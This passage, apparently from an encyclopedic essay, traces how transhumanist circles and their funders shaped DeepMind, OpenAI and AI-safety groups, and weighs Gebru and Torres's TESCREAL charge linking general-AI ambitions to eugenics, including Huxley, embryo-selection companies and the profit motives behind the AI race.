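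The 2013 survey reached a different group, the readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom and Hughes had founded. About half of them called themselves "technoprogressive", Hughes's preferred term for left-leaning transhumanists. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (2013), Hughes reported that a third of the transhumanists in the survey were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism. But the label was vague, since only 52% of its supporters expected abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31% of everyone else. Hughes also said that some Singularitarians thought all other human projects, including enhancement, were pointless compared with a quick and positive singularity, the same ranking Worley had given more than a decade earlier.

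### The argument over the board

Politics made the division worse. In January 2006, critics were calling the association socialist, and Hughes answered them with his survey figures. *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006) classed 22% of members in 2005 as libertarians, 17% as socialists and 21% as other progressives. Hughes had been a member of the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980 and wanted governments to regulate enhancement and pay for everyone to have it. He thought the singularity appealed to libertarians because it seemed to make politics unnecessary. His 2013 survey supports this only partly, since 58% of the radical leftists backed singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else.

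In 2009 the association, by then renamed Humanity+, adopted a new version of the Transhumanist Declaration. The 1998 text had warned against both "ill-motivated technophobia" and extinction. The new one dropped the first warning, added that "not all change is progress", and made reducing existential risks an urgent priority, along with preserving life and health. According to *Problems of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2010), the board made the change at Bostrom's urging. Hughes and Goertzel, then director of research at the Singularity Institute, both voted for it. People who disagreed about the singularity could therefore still agree that new technology might destroy everything they valued.

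They soon disagreed about who should run the organisation. In his 2012 history, Hughes wrote that libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over the board in 2009, pushed out the left, and later came to dominate the movement with Thiel's money. Hughes was on the losing side, so his account is partisan. If he is right about the outcome, the winners did surprisingly little with Humanity+, but most people who wanted to work on superintelligence already had better places to do it.

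### The Future of Humanity Institute

One of those places was the University of Oxford, where Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. For its first few years its staff worked on both projects. In September 2007 the institute's publication list included Bostrom's *Transhumanist valuing* (2007). In the same month, while he was running the institute, the Danish Council on Ethics (2007) described him as the current chair of the WTA, the movement's main membership body.

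Bostrom published a detailed technical plan for brain emulation with Sandberg in 2008 and edited a collection of essays on human enhancement with the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu in 2009. The Future of Humanity Institute also surveyed people on what they expected from human-level machines, and many gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad consequences. Someone who expects this has reason to spend more time on AI than on memory drugs, even if they want both.

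After *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the institute gave AI much more attention. Some of its researchers joined AI companies, including Miles Brundage at OpenAI and Allan Dafoe, who had led the work on AI governance, at DeepMind. The institute closed in April 2024. Its staff blamed a long dispute with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from raising money or hiring since 2020. The closure is therefore weak evidence on whether its two subjects belonged together. Sandberg went to a research centre in Stockholm, and Bostrom kept writing about AI and longer lives, as in his 2026 paper on when to launch a superintelligence.

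### Links to DeepMind and OpenAI

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, worked for Goertzel at Webmind around 2000. By his own account, he later won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch for his doctoral research on machine superintelligence. In 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had started, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

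Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, when they were looking for money for DeepMind. Hassabis has told interviewers that they hoped to meet Thiel there, and that he got Thiel's attention at a party at Thiel's house by talking about chess instead of the company. Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Google bought the company in 2014.

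For OpenAI, the most direct statement comes from Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing an opponent who wanted companies like his to stop, so he may have exaggerated. But he had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its founding that December, it named Thiel and Musk among its donors. Musk had also recommended the book.

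These accounts are good evidence that the movement affected when and how the two companies began. Few investors in 2010 would listen to people who wanted to build general AI, and the Summit was one of the few places to meet those who would. The accounts are much weaker evidence that the companies adopted transhumanist aims. Hassabis had wanted to work on AI since his time as a chess player and game designer. In its founding announcement, OpenAI promised AI that would benefit humanity but did not mention human enhancement. Most of the money later came from Google and Microsoft, and many of the technical ideas came from neural-network researchers with no connection to the Extropians. Critics of the AI industry interpret this history differently.

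People with a shared past do not always agree now. Thiel was once the main funder of Yudkowsky's institute, but according to the Washington Post, he said in private lectures in 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example.

### Who overlaps now

Today the two projects have separate organisations, but some of the same rich people pay for both.

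| Funder | Enhancement or longer life | AI companies | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Methuselah Foundation; Nucleus Genomics, through his fund | DeepMind, OpenAI | the Singularity Institute, in its early years |
| Sam Altman | Retro Biosciences, Merge Labs | OpenAI, which he runs | |
| Vitalik Buterin | SENS Research Foundation (aging) | | MIRI |
| Jaan Tallinn | | DeepMind, Anthropic | MIRI, Future of Humanity Institute |

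Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which hopes to add ten healthy years to human life. In 2025 OpenAI announced that a model it had built with Retro had redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. OpenAI said the new versions worked far better than the originals by some measures in laboratory tests. This is close to the use of AI for enhancement that Bostrom described in 2003, though the results were in cells, not people. OpenAI also has a stake in brain-computer interfaces through Merge Labs.

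Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave about $2.4 million to the SENS Research Foundation in 2018 and more than $4 million to MIRI in 2021. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has said he became interested in AI risk after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has said he invested in such companies partly to have some influence over their approach to safety, so investing in an AI company does not necessarily mean wanting the technology to come sooner.

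Among AI safety researchers, the most visible overlap is in Berkeley, California. Benson-Tilsen, the former MIRI researcher, helped start the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic methods that let parents choose their children's traits. In June 2025 it held a conference on these methods at Lighthaven, a campus owned by the organisation that runs LessWrong. Several attendees wanted cleverer children partly because they feared AI. The Singularitarians of 2000 had set enhancement aside because they thought a superintelligent machine would make it unnecessary. Some of their successors have taken it up again to gain time before anyone builds such a machine.

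## The charge that building general AI is a transhumanist and eugenic project

Some of the first money and encouragement for DeepMind and OpenAI came from transhumanist circles. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think this helps to explain what such companies are trying to do. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they trace the pursuit of general AI back through transhumanism to *eugenics*, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children. On its web page introducing the paper, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, describes the values behind much of this pursuit as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". The charge is grave because American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws and Nazi Germany sterilised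 about 400,000.

The first three letters of the acronym stand for transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism. C is for cosmism, Ben Goertzel's hope that people will merge with technology and spread through the universe. R is for Rationalism, the community around the site LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning. EA is for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. L is for longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter enormously.

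Gebru and Torres make three claims:

1. The seven outlooks form one tradition.
2. The tradition descends from twentieth-century eugenics.
3. The tradition drives the race to build general AI.

Any of these could be true without the others. For instance, a movement could have eugenicists among its founders and still have little effect on what companies build.

### One tradition or several

Torres took part in these movements for about a decade before turning against them, and made the case to a popular audience in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023. The outlooks appeared in roughly the order of the letters in the acronym, and Torres compares them to suburbs that have spread until nobody can find the boundaries. The movements share members. Yudkowsky, for example, was active among the Extropians, became a leading Singularitarian and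 later founded LessWrong. They also share donors. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, lists eight current or former billionaires whom Gebru and Torres connect with the bundle, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Altman.

The overlap is real, but how much it proves depends on who counts as a member. Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven outlooks, but later in the same article as anyone linked to more than one of them, which is a far easier test to pass. Torres calls Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism mere variations of transhumanism, so a single interest could link a person to several outlooks. A donor can also be "linked" to an outlook without believing much of it.

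The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths. Brennan grants that the two men share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Brennan complains that Torres too often assumes that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all.

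This seems right. Catholics and Protestants belong to one tradition and have fought wars over it, so two people can oppose each other and still have something in common. But because members of a tradition can disagree this much, nobody can work out what a person wants from their membership alone. Hughes's 2013 survey showed that even transhumanists disagreed about singularitarianism.

Hughes dislikes the acronym for his own reasons. He and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied to it in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and in November 2025 they were still arguing against the term on the podcast Bungacast (2025). Socialists were among the first to imagine remaking the human body, including the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal in the 1920s. Their successors share many of Torres's objections. In Technoprogressives'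 *Left Transhumanism*, a newsletter interview, the interviewer recalls that when Thiel's money reached the World Transhumanist Association, people began talking about founding communities at sea. The interviewer had wanted longer lives for everyone, including people who could not fly to an unregulated offshore clinic.

Some scholars group these ideas differently. Thomas (2025) adds an "up wing" and a "down wing" to the usual political left and right. The up wing includes techno-utopian views, such as early forms of transhumanism, and the down wing includes critics concerned with environmental justice. This accounts for how Hughes and Thiel can agree about technology and almost nothing else. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language AI executives use, treats transhumanism as one expression of a broader faith that technology is the best way to solve any problem.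 It finds that longtermism can either strengthen that faith or lead people to criticise AI as an existential risk. If AI executives share this broader faith, many of them could sound like transhumanists without having learned anything from the Extropians.

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects on logical grounds that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with several bad ones. This objection works against critics who blame effective altruists for something an Extropian wrote in 1996. It is weaker against the historical claim, because the seven outlooks are connected. Their proponents read one another's work and often knew each other.

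### The evidence for a eugenic inheritance

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. In the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists encouraged people they considered fit to have more children and tried to prevent others from having any. The second, which includes transhumanism, began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Torres calls this *liberal eugenics*, because individuals rather than governments would make the choices.

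Part of the evidence concerns attitudes to race and intelligence. In a 1996 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Bostrom claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and repudiated the message, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, reports that other leading members ranked races by intelligence on the same list, and that some worried that journalists would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists. It also describes a system the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for scoring people's potential, which deducted points for an IQ below 120.

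These messages are good evidence that racist beliefs circulated among people who shaped the movement, but weaker evidence about where the movement's aims came from. Schools, armies and employers also adopted intelligence tests in the twentieth century, so a transhumanist's preoccupation with IQ could have come from almost anywhere. Scoring people for a job is also different from deciding who should have children.

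Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children and humanity would gradually become less intelligent. Torres quotes this passage as a sign of eugenic thinking, and Galton's followers certainly shared that worry. But the passage looks worse when quoted out of context, because Bostrom went on to largely dismiss the risk. He said that IQ scores had in fact been rising, and that genetic change was too slow to matter before other developments made the issue moot.

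### Julian Huxley

Transhumanists cannot dismiss Julian Huxley so easily, because many of them claim him as an ancestor. Huxley was an evolutionary biologist, the first director-general of UNESCO and, from 1959 to 1962, president of the British Eugenics Society. In a 1957 passage reproduced in *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, he wrote that he believed in transhumanism and that once enough people did, humanity would be close to a new existence "as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man".

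The dates in this story are often wrong. Bostrom's history of the movement, like many others, dates Huxley's use of the word "transhumanism" to 1927, but Huxley's earliest known use was in a 1951 lecture, and French writers had used a French version in the 1930s. Globaia says Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the Eugenics Society, but his presidency began two years after the 1957 essay. Huxley is still linked to eugenics after these corrections, because he had already belonged to the society for decades.

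*Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) describes Huxley's transhumanism as an attempt at a "religion for the future". Huxley wanted to combine the humanist belief that people have an essential potential with the evolutionary view that the species is unfinished. In his view, natural selection had produced humans, who could now direct the next stage of evolution. Eugenics fitted naturally into this scheme. In a 1946 pamphlet on UNESCO's purpose, Huxley wrote that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but that the organisation should have the question studied so that the unthinkable might become thinkable.

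He also opposed Nazi race science early on, attacking it in *We Europeans* (1935). In 1939 he and Haldane were among the biologists who signed a statement arguing that nobody could properly compare people's genetic worth until everyone had roughly equal living conditions, and that any genetic improvement required an end to race prejudice. His eugenics therefore differed from that of the people who wrote the sterilisation laws. But he did think society should take an interest in who had children, and he held this view alongside his transhumanism for many years.

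Huxley regarded eugenics and transhumanism as parts of a single programme, but that doesn't prove that the Extropians got their programme from him. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* dates the modern sense of the word to More and his colleagues, whose main interests were long life, personal freedom and intelligent technology, not the birth rate. Later transhumanists kept Huxley's idea that humanity is unfinished and can take charge of its own evolution, but largely abandoned his idea that society should guide reproduction, which had done the most harm.

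Eugenics also continued outside transhumanism, in medical genetics. *The Bare Replacement*, which draws on the archived papers of the American Eugenics Society and the geneticist Curt Stern, finds that geneticists and bioethicists went on defending many eugenic practices from the end of the Second World War to the Human Genome Project. Embryo screening comes from this medical tradition, and clinics would probably offer it today even without the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*.

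### Private choices and their sum

The *Transhumanist FAQ* answers the question "Do transhumanists advocate eugenics?" by condemning the old eugenics movement's coercion and its assumptions about race and class, and it says that parents must be free to decide whether and how to reproduce. Elsewhere in the FAQ, Bostrom makes autonomy a central value and hopes for a world that respects those who choose to remain unenhanced. In *Transhumanist Values*, he says that people have very different ideas of what would improve them, which is a reason to leave the choice to individuals.

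This answers the charge of coercion, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone a state might otherwise sterilise. But parents who select an embryo are choosing for someone else, unlike an adult who takes a memory drug. A defender can reply that selection decides which of several possible children will exist without altering any of them, so the child who is born has lost nothing. That reply is harder to apply to gene editing, because doctors change an embryo that might have developed unedited.

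Critics think private choice can produce much the same results as public policy. Suppose both partners in a group of couples carry a gene for deafness, so that a quarter of their embryos would develop into deaf children. If 80% of the couples choose hearing embryos, the group has 80% fewer deaf children, just as it would if a law made the same share of couples do so. No one has operated on an unwilling patient, but the deaf community would be smaller, and other people might blame the couples who declined for their child's deafness.

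The FAQ makes this pressure more likely. Its answer on eugenics suggests that parents may have a moral responsibility to use such methods once they are safe and effective, though it leaves the judgement to their conscience. Parents are less free to refuse when doctors, relatives and insurers all treat the choice as a duty. The methods could also reproduce old divisions without anybody intending it, because rich couples can afford more embryos and the available scores for intelligence are less accurate for people without European ancestry.

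Private selection resembles state eugenics only up to a point, because parents want different things, and a state that enforces one standard for everybody can change a population much more thoroughly. Public policy could also reduce some of the harm, for example by paying for deaf schools or banning insurers from penalising parents. Which of these harms private selection causes matters more than whether it should be called "eugenics", and anyone can object to them without accepting the claims about AI.

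### Embryo companies and AI money

Companies now sell prospective parents the means to select embryos for intelligence. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the first companies to sell genetic scores for embryos screened for disease and refused to select for height, IQ or eye colour, until Nucleus Genomics saw an opportunity and broke with this practice in 2025. Live Science (2026) lists four companies that sell such scores, Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus, and reports that many prospective parents say in surveys that they are interested.

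Several of their backers made money from AI or are investing in it. Thiel and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, are among the investors in this group of companies, according to Business Standard (2025). Another start-up, Preventive, wants to edit embryos instead of choosing among them. It has raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025), which names the cryptocurrency billionaire Brian Armstrong and Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin, as backers. Business Standard names Altman himself as a backer. Because American law prevents such work, Preventive has been looking at doing it in places such as the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will not start human trials until it has established that the method is safe.

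The Washington Post's *Inside the Silicon Valley push to breed super-babies* connects Orchid with a movement to raise birth rates. Thiel, who supported Orchid's founder early on, has argued along with Musk and Vice President J. D. Vance that falling birth rates threaten the future of industrialised countries. Combining concern about how many children a nation has with a product for choosing which children are born goes beyond individual choice, and is closer to the old eugenics than anything in the FAQ. But an investor may want more babies to be born without wanting only certain people to have them.

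The results may also fall well short of the ambitions. Two bioethicists write in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* that they would share the usual fears about Nucleus if its product worked as claimed. They compare Nucleus to Theranos, the failed blood-testing company, though they see no sign of deliberate deception. If they are right, parents are paying for a choice that changes little, and the social effects will come mostly from the belief that some embryos are better than others.

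Some investors explicitly connect embryo selection with AI. Longreads (2026), introducing an investigation by Abby Vesoulis for Mother Jones, says they dream of children brilliant enough to outsmart the superintelligent machines they are funding. This supports Torres's claim that the same circle of people is interested in both. It fits the third claim less well, because here the prospect of superintelligent AI is a motive for selecting embryos, and Gebru and Torres need evidence of influence in the other direction.

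### Why companies build general AI

Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google want profits, but calls the TESCREAL outlooks "no less integral" to the race to build general AI. Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who work on general AI do not share these outlooks. Their claim is therefore that the outlooks set the goal of building it. History gives this some support. Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", hoped for AI that would go beyond humanity. DeepMind and OpenAI both had early backers who had learned about the idea from Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

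However, the goal of building general AI is older than the organised transhumanist movement. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Most AI researchers later settled for narrower problems, so it is fair to say that transhumanists helped keep the larger ambition alive and revive it.

Most of the money that now sustains the race came from elsewhere. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, led by the investment company SoftBank. That round was the largest a private technology start-up had ever raised. Investors on that scale presumably want a financial return, whatever their views on posthumans.

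Torres could answer that profit explains why investors fund AI but not why companies chose a general system over specialised tools. But generality is profitable too, since a company can train one model and sell it to lawyers, programmers and hospitals. Governments can also want powerful AI for their armies and economies without any interest in enhancing their citizens. In 2017 the Chinese government announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and American politicians have often defended fast development as a way to stay ahead of China.

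The founders' messages to one another are better evidence of their motives than their social connections. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email later became public through a lawsuit. Altman was thinking about a rival, but Bostrom had done much to spread the belief that someone will inevitably build such a machine and that it matters enormously who does.

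*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines this sense of inevitability. In a 2024 essay, Altman presented AI as the natural result of thousands of years of discovery, which led to people learning to "melt sand" and turn it into computer chips. This wording hides that particular firms and investors, responding to particular incentives, produced the technology and could have made other choices. The criticism doesn't depend on transhumanism, since a company that wanted only to make money would also benefit if the public thought its product was inevitable.

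Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers should build well-defined systems for particular purposes, because nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything. They add that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, especially to marginalised groups. Engineers could accept the argument about testing even if the whole history were wrong.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, accepts the eugenic lineage and tests the point about neglect. The study used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race. The classification method helps explain this low number, because each paper could belong to only one field and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would usually count as ethics. The 254 papers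 that focused on race, in any field, provide a better test, and only three of them described racial harm as a matter of safety. So safety researchers and those who study racism in AI work largely separately. The figures cannot show whether this is because of eugenics or because researchers with different training publish in different places.

The historical record supports the first of the three claims if "tradition" means a network of people who shared ideas, donors and arguments, but refutes it if the word means a common programme. The record on eugenics includes Huxley, the racist messages of 1996 and a continuing interest in heritable intelligence, but also an explicit rejection of coercion. No document yet shows that the movement's founders took their aims from the eugenicists. The causal claim remains conjecture. Transhumanists probably helped general AI get serious funding earlier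 than it otherwise would have. Showing that they still drive the race would require evidence that a company chose a general system for transhumanist reasons, against the incentives of profit and rivalry, and nobody has produced an example.
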